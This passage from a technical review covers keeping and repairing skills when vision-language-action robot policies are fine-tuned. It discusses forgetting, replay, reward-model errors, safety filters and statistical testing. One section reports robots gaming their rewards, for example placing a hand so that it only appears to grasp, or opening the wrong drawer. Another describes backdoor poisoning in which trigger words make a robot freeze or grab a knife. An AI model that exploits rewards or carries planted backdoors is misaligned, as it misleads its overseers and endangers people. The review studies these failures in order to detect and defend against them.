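How often training used the store mattered more. Backward transfer was −21.1 when 5% of batches came from replay, −8.75 at 10% and +1.5 at 20%. At 50% it rose to +8.68, but the robot learned new tasks less well. Backward transfer can make a method like this look better than it is, because a task that rises from 60 to 75 counts as +15, while one that falls from 100 to 95 counts as −5 despite ending higher.

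A fixed replay share did not suit every task sequence. When Zhu and colleagues alternated between single-arm and two-armed tasks, the robot lost two-armed skills each time it learned a single-arm one, probably because the single-arm data taught the other arm to keep still. They raised the replay share to 30% and sampled two-armed recordings twice as often. With these changes, average backward transfer over all ten tasks was −2.7.

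### When the same output means a different movement

A robot can also lose a skill through a change in the numbers around the network. Most VLAs output actions on a scale from about −1 to 1, and software converts these to physical movements using the range found in the training data. This is called action normalization. If low and high are the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded movements, then

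movement = low + (output + 1)/2 × (high − low)

Suppose a joint moved between −10 and +10 degrees in the old data, so an output of 0.5 means 5 degrees. If the team recomputes the range from a new task in which the joint moved only between −2 and +2 degrees, the same output means 1 degree. Every old movement shrinks to a fifth of its size, even though the weights haven't changed.

Zhu and colleagues got the best results by computing the range from the first task and keeping it for all the others. This works only if the first task involves large enough movements. *FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead computes the range from eight calibration runs recorded before any task training, then keeps it fixed. In these runs, a person steers the robot through the reaches, grasps, pushes and turns it is likely to need. This method did best in all four of the paper's real-robot task sequences.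 A very wide range would be safe, but it would squeeze fine movements into a small part of the scale.

### The simulated robots that hardly forgot

Two months before the real-robot study, *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) reported almost the opposite result. The team used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter VLA on five simulated tasks, one after another, with no protection against forgetting. Average success rose from 56.9% to 81.2%, and success on earlier tasks fell by only 0.3 percentage points. The model also improved slightly on tasks it had not practised.

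They used low-rank updates, often called LoRA, which freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train a correction made from two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, B might be 4,096 by 32 and A might be 32 by 4,096. Training then adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Hu and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time to see what prevented the forgetting:

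| Version | Final average success | Points lost on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, low-rank, large VLA | 81.2% | 0.3 |
| Supervised training on demonstrations instead | 29.9% | 78.7 |
| All weights trained | 7.3% | 40.9 |
| Small policy (12 million parameters) | 13.1% | 11.4 |

The small policy's loss looks modest only because it had learned little that it could lose.

They attribute the first change to the way reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of actions the policy already tries. Supervised training can push the policy towards a demonstrated action that it would almost never choose, which takes a larger change in behaviour.

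Something other than the low rank may protect the old skills. With rank 512 instead of 32, the updates were about as complex as those from training all the weights, yet the robot lost only 0.6 points. Training all the weights, though, changed them about ten times as much by one measure of total size, and the change was spread very unevenly across the layers.

### Which differences explain the gap

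The learning signal is the most plausible explanation for the forgetting. Supervised training lost 78.7 points in simulation and a similar 81 on the real robot, although the tasks, models and scoring all differed. If real tasks were simply harder to retain, supervised training should have lost less in simulation.

The size of the update also matters. Zhu and colleagues trained every weight, and doing so in simulation caused heavy forgetting even with reinforcement learning. A low-rank update alone evidently doesn't prevent this, because supervised training with one also caused heavy forgetting on the same simulated tasks.

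Zhu and colleagues also object that simulation studies compute action ranges over the whole task sequence in advance, which gives the robot information about tasks it has not met yet. This is a fair criticism, but the extra information probably doesn't explain the gap, because the supervised version in simulation presumably had it too and still forgot earlier tasks.

The choice of tasks is a more serious concern. In all five tasks of the main simulated test, the robot picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate, and only the bowl's starting place differs. Practising one may well help with the others, whereas practising pressing a button does little for folding a towel. The model had also trained on a few demonstrations from the benchmark, and the researchers chose tasks at which it already sometimes succeeded. The result therefore applies to improving existing skills, which is what many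 repairs involve, but not to teaching a missing one.

Evidence from outside robotics suggests that forgetting depends on how familiar the new tasks are. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on five recent sets of problems, including navigation puzzles and financial charts, that the models were unlikely to have seen before. With the reinforcement learning algorithm that Hu and colleagues used, average accuracy fell from 59.3% just after learning each set to 48.5% at the end of training. With supervised training, it fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%.

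Robots can also forget under reinforcement learning. In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with low-rank updates to train a policy on eight simulated tasks in turn, and average success fell from 63.7% to 11.7%. The policy practised inside a world model, a network that predicts what the robot would see next, and was not a large pretrained VLA. They also tested π0, a large VLA, but trained it partly on old attempts instead of only on fresh ones, and it lost 61.4 points. Neither test repeats the recipe of Hu and colleagues exactly, so the results don't refute it, but they show that small departures from it can cause severe forgetting.

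Nobody has yet tested reinforcement learning with low-rank updates on a real robot over tasks as different as towels and buttons. Matching the simulated robot's 10,240 attempts at each of its five tasks would take a real robot about 850 hours, at one minute per attempt. Until somebody tries it, a team would be unwise to rely on reinforcement learning alone to preserve old skills.

### Remembering a task only under the old conditions

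The real and simulated results on replay agree, but most of these tests checked old skills under the same conditions as the stored data. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) trained π0 with replay on four groups of LIBERO tasks, then tested it both under standard conditions and with changes to the camera, lighting, object layout, starting position or wording. Under standard conditions, the average loss on earlier tasks was at most 2.6 percentage points. Under the changed conditions, it was 16 to 48 points, and success often dropped to almost zero after one or two further tasks.

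The model seems to have kept some of the information it needed about the changed scenes, but in a form that its later layers may no longer use correctly. A simple readout trained on the model's internal features from the changed scenes could partly recover where the gripper and the object were, while one trained on features from the standard scenes could not.

A stored demonstration filmed in the morning may preserve a deployed robot's skill only in morning light. Storing demonstrations from varied lighting, cameras and homes would presumably protect more, though Ruiz and colleagues didn't test this. The choice of scene also matters when testing for regressions, because rerunning the old tasks in the old scene would have missed nearly all of this damage.

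### Rehearsing without the old data

A customer who fine-tunes a company's VLA usually has no access to its training data, but can record what the model does before changing it. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026) recorded π0.5's behavior before fine-tuning it on a two-armed robot that differed slightly in hardware from the robots in the model's training data. The unmodified model reached for the right object but could not grasp it.

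Training on 30 demonstrations of picking up cubes fixed the robot's grasp, but the robot no longer put objects where it was told and failed all 20 pick-and-place trials. The researchers then went back to the original model and trained it on an equal mix of the demonstrations and recordings of that model attempting pick-and-place. Success at pick-and-place rose to 55%, and success with the cubes rose from 65% to 90%.

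Every grasp in those recordings had failed, but the runs still showed the robot approaching the right object and moving towards the right container. The demonstrations showed it how to grasp. However, in a version whose demonstrations covered inserting toy gears, the robot became worse at grasping ordinary objects, perhaps because it had seen only failed grasps of them. One policy trained with badly filtered recordings also performed worse than one trained on demonstrations alone.

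Successful runs are safer to rehearse when the model can produce them. In simulation, training the starting policy on two new stacking tasks cut its success on ten old ones from 90.8% to 16.6%. Rehearsing ten of its own runs of each old task, without removing the failures, kept success at 70.6%. Rehearsing stored expert demonstrations instead kept it at 85.6%.

*Dream to Remember* uses a world model to generate rehearsal data for the old tasks. Its large policy stays frozen while a small network steers the noise, as in DSRL. Freezing the large policy does not prevent forgetting if all tasks share the small network. Without rehearsal, the robot lost 78.3 points on earlier tasks over a sequence of eight. Rehearsing with generated data reduced the loss to 8.3 points, about the same as with stored recordings (11.6), and required keeping roughly 400 images instead of 59,000.

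The imagined scenes didn't have to be very accurate. Policies trained to copy demonstrations replayed in the same world model succeeded 19.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for policies that copied the real ones. The world model was therefore a poor place to learn a new task, but it was accurate enough to preserve the small network's behavior in familiar situations. On a real arm, Tharwat and colleagues improved performance on three tasks, one after another, by an average of 30 percentage points and kept the whole gain. Without rehearsal, the final gain was only 15 points.

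### Limiting how far the model changes

Other remedies restrict the update itself. They need little or no old data, but a restriction that protects old skills can also block the repair.

Low-rank updates show the tradeoff between keeping old skills and learning new ones. In simulated tests by Garg and colleagues, success on old tasks was 28.0% after low-rank updates and 16.6% after training that changed every weight. Neither rate would be acceptable in service. When stored demonstrations were added, the two methods preserved old skills about equally well, but low-rank updates achieved only 77% success on new tasks, compared with 97% for training that changed every weight.

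Another approach penalises the new policy for behaving differently from the old one:

loss = task loss + β × KL(old policy, new policy)

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) found that, in simulation, such a penalty let OpenVLA match ordinary reinforcement learning with half as many training steps. The tests measured success in unfamiliar scenes, not on earlier tasks.

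The penalty can leave old skills unprotected because training usually computes it on data from the new task. A robot learning to close lids is penalised for closing them differently, but not for folding shirts differently. Luo and colleagues found that this penalty slowed learning without reliably reducing forgetting. Computing it on old situations would fix this, and the imagined rehearsal in *Dream to Remember* works this way.

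Without old situations, a team can try to protect the weights that matter most to old tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, an established method, adds the penalty

λ × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

where θᵢ is a weight, Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the old behaviour is to it, and λ is the overall strength. Luo and colleagues use a cheaper rule and penalise changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. Their vision-language model finished with 67.3% accuracy, compared with 55.9% for the best ordinary reinforcement learning method. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%, so the choice of weights made the difference.

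Merging is simpler still. The team fine-tunes the model freely, then moves only part of the way from the old weights to the new ones:

θ_merged = θ_old + m (θ_new − θ_old)

With m = 0.5, the robot gets half of the change but perhaps much less than half of the repair. In tests by Hu and colleagues, average success was 66.0% with a merging method called RETAIN and 66.1% with elastic weight consolidation, well below the 81.2% without either. But the unprotected robot had hardly forgotten anything, so these tests could show only the two methods' drawbacks. Supervised training, where forgetting is severe, would be a fairer test.

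Freezing whole parts of the model is another option, but it is hard to know which parts to freeze. Ruiz and colleagues found that π0's image-processing layers changed little, while the layers that combine images with language and those that produce actions drifted more, so freezing the image layers would probably prevent little forgetting. When Garg and colleagues froze different parts of π0.5, every version did worse than one trained in full.

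Separate modules avoid forgetting altogether, because a new task never changes an old task's weights. In *Dream to Remember*, one small network per task averaged 91.3% success, compared with 74.9% for a single shared network. However, training on one task can't improve another, and the number of modules grows with every repair, as with add-ons for single steps. Separate modules seem worth these drawbacks for a few well-defined repairs, but for a fleet with hundreds of repairs, replay combined with occasional retraining from the original model, as in RECAP, is probably easier to manage.

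### Repairs that come with a proof

None of these remedies guarantees anything about a particular old skill. Provable repair does, by treating the problem as one of constraints. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), engineers list some inputs x and set limits on the output N(x) for each:

A N(x) ≤ b

where A and b are numbers that encode the limits. The method then finds the smallest change to the weights of one layer that satisfies all of them.

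Suppose the two-weight policy must output at least 0.9 in the failing case and between 0.9 and 1.1 in the old task. The smallest total change that meets both requirements raises the first weight by 0.4, to 0.9, and lowers the second by 0.3, to 0.2. The output is then 0.9 in the failing case and 1.1 in the old task, each exactly at its limit.

This is harder in a deep network, because changing a weight can also change which later units switch on. The method keeps two copies of each layer, one that determines which units are on and one that computes the values, and changes only the second. The output then depends linearly on the weights of the chosen layer, so linear programming can find the smallest change that works, or show that no change to that layer will.

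That guarantee covers only the listed inputs, and a robot's camera almost never takes exactly the same picture twice. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) repairs a whole region of inputs by adding a small patch network whose effect fades quickly outside that region. The paper proves that the patch fixes the fault, that it doesn't make a correct region incorrect if its effect fades quickly enough, and that later patches don't undo earlier ones.

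More recent work has moved towards repairing transformers, the type of network inside a VLA. *WARP* (2026) concerns guaranteed repair of the inner layers of language transformers, and cites earlier work on provable repair of vision transformers.

Repairing a robot policy would still be a much larger problem. One layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights gives the solver 16.8 million unknowns. If a two-armed robot outputs 50 actions of 14 numbers each, setting an upper and a lower limit on every number creates 1,400 constraints for a single camera frame, and protecting one minute of video at 30 frames a second would take about 2.5 million constraints. Many VLAs also refine each action over several passes through the same weights, so the output no longer depends linearly on those weights.

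Writing the limits may be harder than solving for them. Engineers can specify the right label for a photograph, but there are many good ways to move an arm towards a shirt, and a tight limit around one would rule out the others. Simple safety limits, such as a maximum gripper force near a glass, are easier to write. The small add-on networks that some teams train for a single step, with only a few hundred units per layer, seem a more realistic starting point. Even then, the proof would cover only the commands the network sends, which a worn joint could still carry out wrongly.

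## Wrong rewards, damage during practice and bad data

An update can preserve every old skill and still make a robot worse if the reward was wrong or the recordings were bad. Practice can also break the robot, or whatever it is holding, before producing any update.

### How a judge's mistakes become training data

A robot that practises all day needs a way to determine which attempts succeeded. Teams increasingly use a vision-language model to judge this from video. When the model wrongly marks a failed attempt as a success, training teaches the robot to copy that attempt or aim for the same result.

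Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 10% of them. The judge recognises 95% of successes but also passes 5% of failures:

- 100 attempts succeed, and the judge records 95 of them.
- 900 attempts fail, and the judge records 45 of those as successes too.
- Of the 140 recorded successes, 45 are false, which is 32%.

If the robot succeeded half the time, the same judge would record 475 true successes and 25 false ones, so only 5% of the recorded successes would be false. Judging errors therefore do the most harm to weak skills, which are the ones that need repair.

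A stricter judge helps, even if it misses many successes. If it recognised only 80% of successes but passed only 1% of failures, the robot with the weak skill would get 80 true successes and 9 false ones, or 10% false. The reward model in *VLAW* (2026) passed too many failures when it gave a plain yes or no, so the system accepts a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This greatly reduced the false successes. However, a stricter judge takes more robot time, because the robot has to repeat the successes that the judge rejects.

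### How good the judges are

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, measured what a judge's errors cost on a real arm. The robot practised two tasks with DSRL, the method that steers a policy's noise, and only the source of the reward changed. They tested each result in 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 5% | 10% |
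| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward 8B is a model trained to score robots' attempts from 1 to 5. Robot datasets contain few failures, so more were created by pairing videos of successes with different instructions or by cutting the videos short. In simulation, more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

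Results were less encouraging in a broader test, *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), which had 13 models judge 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact. The models usually noticed when a robot moved the wrong object, but often missed an empty grip or a slipping grasp.

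RoboReward 8B ranked first of 22 models on its developers' own benchmark but scored only 0.62 on another, below the 0.68 of the general-purpose model it was built from. The benchmarks use different formats (a score from 1 to 5 in one, yes or no in the other), but a team should still test a reward model on its own robot before trusting it.

Navasardyan and colleagues read one model's reasoning and found that it tended to judge doubtful cases as successes. Longer reasoning didn't help, since its wrong answers came with more reasoning than its right ones. Cropping the video to the area that decides the outcome raised the best model's score by about two points, correcting 223 judgments but making 160 correct ones wrong. Newer models may do better, but no model can determine how deep a peg sits if the camera doesn't show it. For such tasks, Han and colleagues suggest measuring force, touch or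 the object's position.

### How robots exploit a reward

Random errors in the reward mostly waste data. Consistent errors are worse, because reinforcement learning finds whatever behavior scores well. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case in which people judged a robot's grasps on a screen. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth solved the problem.

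Such exploitation can be hard to spot because the success rate can rise at the same time. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from a model called Robometer. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. When the rewards came from the simulator's record of the drawers, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate hardly changed.

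The fault also appeared on a real arm. In 120 trials of each version, the robot opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the true outcome.

The usual checks would have missed this, because success went up and Robometer had an AUC of 0.85 for telling successes from failures. But most failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognise. Robometer's AUC for telling the right drawer from the wrong one was 0.54, little better than guessing.

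The formula that Learning While Deploying uses for single actions also explains why both outcomes became more common. For whole attempts it becomes

π_new(attempt) ∝ π_old(attempt) × exp(r / β)

where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training holds the policy near its starting point. The table applies this with an illustrative β of 0.5, treating every attempt as if it earned the average reward for its outcome:

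| Outcome | Share before training | Average reward | Predicted share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Neither | 69% | 0.18 | 47% |

After training, the robot actually opened the right drawer 27% of the time and the wrong one 25% of the time. Training could reinforce opening the wrong drawer whenever its score was above the overall average of 0.32, even if opening the right drawer scored higher.

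This suggests a check that a team can run before any training. The robot makes some attempts with its current policy, people label the outcomes, and the reward model scores them. If a harmful kind of failure scores above the attempts it could replace, training will probably make it more common. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 attempts for the check, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training.

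They also found a repair. After each simulated attempt, the software puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, redraws the images and scores those. Opening the wrong drawer then scores 0.19 on average, below the 0.27 average for all attempts. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of real trials and succeeded about as often as those trained with Robometer's ordinary scores. In a simulated stacking task, ordinary training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%, and the repair reduced it to zero. The repair needs a simulator, but a team that practises only on real robots can still run the check, and it would be sensible to have people label a sample of attempts throughout training.

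### Limits on force, speed and space

Practice can be unsafe even with a correct reward, because the robot has to try movements whose results it can't predict. The simplest protection is a limit in the control software that the policy can't change.

A single force limit is awkward for assembly. If it is low, the robot moves sluggishly, and if it is high, the robot can crush a connector. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) therefore tightens the limit on contact:

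F_limit = α(|F_measured|) × F_max

Here α is 1 when the robot touches nothing, and α decreases as the measured force rises. If the maximum is 50 newtons and α is 0.3 in firm contact, the robot can push with at most 15 newtons. Limiting the force also saves data, because a violent collision usually ends the attempt early.

Speed limits reduce the damage from collisions, because halving an arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. Workspace limits keep the arm away from people and furniture, but they don't protect a glass inside the permitted area.

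Training can also discourage rough movements before the robot practises in the real world. *SLAC* (2025) does this in simulation by penalising large or sudden actions, collisions and excessive force. Such penalties make rough movements rarer but don't rule them out.

The robot also has to recover from problems without making them worse. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines simple geometric limits with a recovery routine that replays part of a successful demonstration when practice stalls. Other systems train a separate recovery policy, but Han and colleagues point out that such a policy can be too cautious. If it always returns the robot to easy positions, practice continues smoothly but never includes the situations that cause failures.

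| Protection | What it ensures | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit | The controller never commands more than the set force | An accurate force sensor and a fast controller |
| Speed limit | The arm hits things with less energy | Motors that follow their commands |
| Workspace limit | The limited parts of the arm stay inside the area | Correct joint readings and a fixed base |
| Penalties in training | Nothing for any single movement | A simulator that resembles the real task |
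| Recovery policy | Nothing, but it often restores a usable position | A situation that the robot can still undo |

### Safety filters

A safety filter checks every command just before the robot carries it out, and changes only the dangerous ones. Many filters use a control barrier function h, a number that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that each command must meet:

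dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is zero at the edge and grows with h. The robot may approach danger, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. Among the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one nearest to the policy's choice.

Take a gripper that must stay at least 2 cm from a glass. If x is the distance in centimetres, then h = x − 2. Let the filter set the gripper's speed directly, and let α(h) be 2h per second. The gripper may then approach at up to 2(x − 2) centimetres per second. Suppose the policy always wants to approach at 15:

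- At 12 cm the limit is 20, so the command passes unchanged.
- At 4 cm the limit is 4, so the filter cuts the speed from 15 to 4.
- At 2 cm the limit is 0, and the gripper stops.

Ames and colleagues prove that a robot starting in the safe region stays there under such a filter. The proof assumes that h changes smoothly, the equations describe the robot's motion correctly, and some available command always meets the condition.

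Each of these can fail. If the camera overestimates the distance by 3 cm, the gripper will hit the glass before the measured distance falls to 2 cm. If someone pushes the glass towards the gripper at 30 cm per second, the gripper has to back away just as fast, and a slower arm has no safe command left. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) shows that when outside forces disturb the robot, it is only guaranteed to stay within a somewhat larger region than intended. Engineers therefore need a margin that covers both disturbances and measurement errors.

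*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) applied such a filter to a VLA without retraining it. The system builds a 3D map of obstacles from its sensors and computes a barrier function from the map. It then checks hundreds of points on the arm and on any object the arm is holding. In 1,600 simulated runs among obstacles, the share without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the share that also completed the task rose from 18.3% to 52.1%.

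Without protection for the held object, only 76.7% of runs avoided collisions. The collisions that remained with this protection came from obstacles the sensors didn't detect, objects that slipped in the gripper and flaws in the simulator. On one group of tasks, overall success fell from 49.5% to 39.0%, often because the filter pushed the arm off course and the VLA then tried to pick up the wrong object. A real arm also completed two pick-and-place tasks while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, which shows that the filter can run fast enough but doesn't give a collision rate.

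A map of obstacles can't show that a bag is about to spill. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) learns the barrier function from data so that it can cover such harms. On a real robot, the resulting safety filter prevented unsafe movements, but from some starting positions it occasionally pushed the policy into unfamiliar situations, lowering the policy's success rate. A learned barrier can also be wrong, so the proof no longer guarantees that the bag won't spill.

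These tests used finished policies, and a robot that is still exploring would probably need the filter more often. When the filter intervenes, the recordings should contain the command the robot carried out. Otherwise the critic may learn that moving fast toward a glass is harmless, because the filter stopped the arm every time. Han and colleagues add that frequent interventions can hide that a policy is getting worse, so a team should track how often they happen.

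### Mistaken corrections and feedback loops

People who are trying to help can also produce bad data. In the eight-person study of corrections, about three in ten takeovers left the robot further from its goal, and a method that copies every correction also learns from those.

One remedy is to let a critic decide how much each recorded action counts. Hao and colleagues, who developed the retry method FAR, found this necessary for the robot's own attempts as well, because copying all of them can make the policy worse. They train the policy only on demonstrations and successful attempts, with the weight

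w = exp(A / η)

where A is the advantage and η sets how strongly it counts. With η = 0.3, an action with an advantage of +0.3 counts 7.4 times as much as one with −0.3. Failed attempts train only the critic. A team could weight human corrections in the same way, though a critic may undervalue deliberate retreats.

A policy that trains on its own successes can lose useful behaviors even when the recordings are correct. Suppose a robot uses an unusual grip in 2% of its successful attempts, and that grip is the only one that works on wet glasses. A batch of 50 successes has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of not including the grip. A policy trained only on such a batch may stop using it, and later practice can't bring it back if the robot never tries it. Mixing in the original demonstrations prevents this, as does restarting each round from the pretrained model and training on all the data collected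 so far.

A second kind of loop arises if the reward model also learns from the robot's attempts, because the policy then determines what the reward model is trained on, while the reward model determines what the policy learns. Han and colleagues warn that agreement between the two may increase while the robot's real performance falls. They recommend checking the reward against measurements or labels that neither model trains on. A second model trained on the same videos wouldn't be independent. The drawer experiment supports this advice, since the simulator's record of the drawers revealed a problem that Robometer's scores had missed.

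### Poisoned recordings

Someone may also corrupt the data on purpose. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a few recordings that train the robot to make a useless or harmful movement when it encounters a trigger, such as an odd word or an object on the table. The robot works normally until the trigger appears.

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested this on a real arm that moves a Lego brick, using a small VLA and a trigger word in the instruction:

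| Poisoned recordings added to 320 clean ones | Success with a normal instruction | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned recordings, the trigger word made the robot move to a fixed position and stay there. The top row shows that a strange word lowers even a clean model's performance, so poisoning accounts for only part of the drop. The experiment covered one task, one model and one trigger word.

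Other attacks take over the robot's movements instead of stopping it. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), poisoning 1% of the data let the attacker redirect the robot in an average of 78.2% of simulated runs across four VLAs. *TMT* (2026) demonstrates an existing attack on a real robot told to put a carrot in a pot. When an eggplant is on the table, the robot picks up a knife instead.

If 100 robots contribute equal amounts of data, a single hijacked robot or customer account supplies one per cent of the total. A fleet therefore has little protection if an attacker needs to control only that share.

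Ordinary tests won't reveal a backdoor unless they include the trigger. Bühler and Schutera call for tracking the source of each recording, which would also let a team remove a suspect's contributions and retrain, and they suggest auditing the data. Their poisoned recordings repeated one image and one command throughout, so a simple search for frozen video would have found them, but a careful attacker could make the recordings look normal. They also report that existing general defences, such as cleaning up the instructions, don't stop attacks on VLAs.

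*TMT* presents a detector that looks for signs of a backdoor while the robot works. It also reports early results on cleaning poisoned models, which still succeeded at 91.8% to 94.6% of normal simulated tasks afterwards. This shows that cleaning does little harm to ordinary skills, but not that it removes the backdoor. So far, the evidence that poisoning works is stronger than the evidence for any defence.

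### One bad update, many robots

Sharing a policy can also make robots fail at the same time. Suppose each of 100 robots has a 2% chance of a serious fault in any week. If the faults are unrelated, about two robots fail in a typical week, and ten or more fail in less than one week in 10,000. If instead the faults come from a weekly update to the shared policy, and 2% of updates cause a serious fault, the average is still two failures a week, but all 100 robots fail together about once a year.

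One technician can handle two failed robots, but a hundred failures can stop a warehouse, and spare robots don't help if they run the same policy. The faulty robots also add many bad attempts to the shared training data, which may then be used to train the next version. Continuous updating leaves little time to react, because new weights can reach the robots in under a minute.

In the phone-packing experiments with 16 robots, just sampling all successes equally left the shared policy worse than it was before practice, even without an attacker or a software bug.

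Releasing each update to a few robots first limits the damage a bad update can do. Keeping force limits and safety filters outside the update prevents a bad policy from weakening them. Labelling every recording with the policy version that produced it lets a team exclude a bad version's data from later training.

Going back to the old version can take more than restoring the old weights. Han and colleagues note that the model, its stored memories, its tools and its controller may all have to return to compatible versions. For example, an old policy combined with a new action range could make every movement too large.

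## Testing a repaired policy before release

A bad update can stop a whole fleet, so a team needs to find the damage before any customer's robot runs the new policy. That takes four steps:

1. Reproduce the original failure with the old version, then run the new version under the same conditions.
2. Test variations of the failure, including some that training left out.
3. Retest everything that worked before.
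4. Repeat the tests on robots that supplied no training data.

Running the old version in the same test shows whether the original failure still occurs. If it doesn't, something else has changed (perhaps a technician tightened the camera mount), and a success by the new version is not evidence that the repair worked. The old version's failure rate also helps determine how many trials the test needs. If it fails 20% of the time, an unrepaired robot would still have an 11% chance of getting through ten trials without a failure (0.8¹⁰), and a 4% chance of getting through 14.

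Tests should include variations that change several conditions at once. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, cites a benchmark in which changing one condition cut success by a third to a half, while changing all of them together cut it by more than three quarters.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a stool-assembly policy corrected on just one robot almost never succeeded on others. Testing only on the robots that supplied the data could hide a problem like this.

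Test cases lose their value once a team has trained on them. For a cable-routing task, *Mulligan* (2026) drew 15 new starting positions after the last round of data collection and scored the policies from every round on them.

### How many trials a claim needs

A success rate from a few trials is only an estimate. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

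where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The flower-arranging robots in the fleet experiment succeeded in 118 of 120 trials before practice (95% confidence interval 94.1% to 99.5%) and 119 of 120 after it (95.4% to 99.9%). The published table correctly lists this as a 50% reduction in failures, but the number of failures fell only from two to one.

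A perfect score can also mislead when there are few trials. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the 95% lower limit on the true success rate is only 83.2%, according to *Physical AI*. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than about 1% of the time, a team needs 300 trials without a failure, because a robot that failed exactly 1% of the time would have a 4.9% chance of succeeding in all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰). Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

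Comparing two versions takes even more trials, because both results are uncertain. The approximate number for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 90% against 95%, this comes to about 430 trials per version. At two minutes per trial, including the reset, testing both versions would take about 29 hours.

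Few projects run enough trials to compare success rates reliably. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* covers 113 papers on methods, 89 of which report tests on real robots. Nineteen of those 89 don't report the number of trials. Among papers that give a number for each task or condition, ten is the most common. Even 20 trials of each method can't reliably distinguish success rates 20 percentage points apart, according to the survey.

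These calculations assume independent trials, but trials on the same robot share its worn joints and its slightly crooked camera. A standard correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials per robot and ρ measures how alike outcomes on the same robot are. With an illustrative ρ of 0.05, 60 trials on each of two robots are worth only about 30 independent ones, while ten trials on each of 12 robots are worth about 83. If a team can afford only 120 trials, it should spread them over as many robots as possible.

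### Counting what an update fixed and broke

A paired test runs both versions from the same starting positions and counts the cases in which the outcome changed. Here is an invented example with 20 starting positions for each task:

| Task | Old version | New version | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the lid on a box (the repair) | 4 | 19 | 15 | 0 |
| Fold a shirt | 19 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
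| Stack bowls | 18 | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Hang up a cup | 17 | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| Press a button | 20 | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Total out of 100 | 78 | 85 | 19 | 12 |

The average rises by seven percentage points, yet three of the five tasks get worse.

McNemar's test can show how likely such counts would be by chance. It uses only the cases where one version succeeded and the other failed. If the update made no difference, each of these cases would be equally likely to be a fix or a break. For the lid, the chance of all 15 being fixes would then be about 1 in 33,000, so the repair clearly worked.

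The damage is harder to establish. The shirt task's four breaks among five changed cases could easily be chance, since at least that many would occur by chance 19% of the time. The four older tasks together have 12 breaks among 16 changed cases, and at least that many would occur by chance only 3.8% of the time. A team should decide to pool the older tasks before testing, so that it can't try different groupings until one produces the result it wants.

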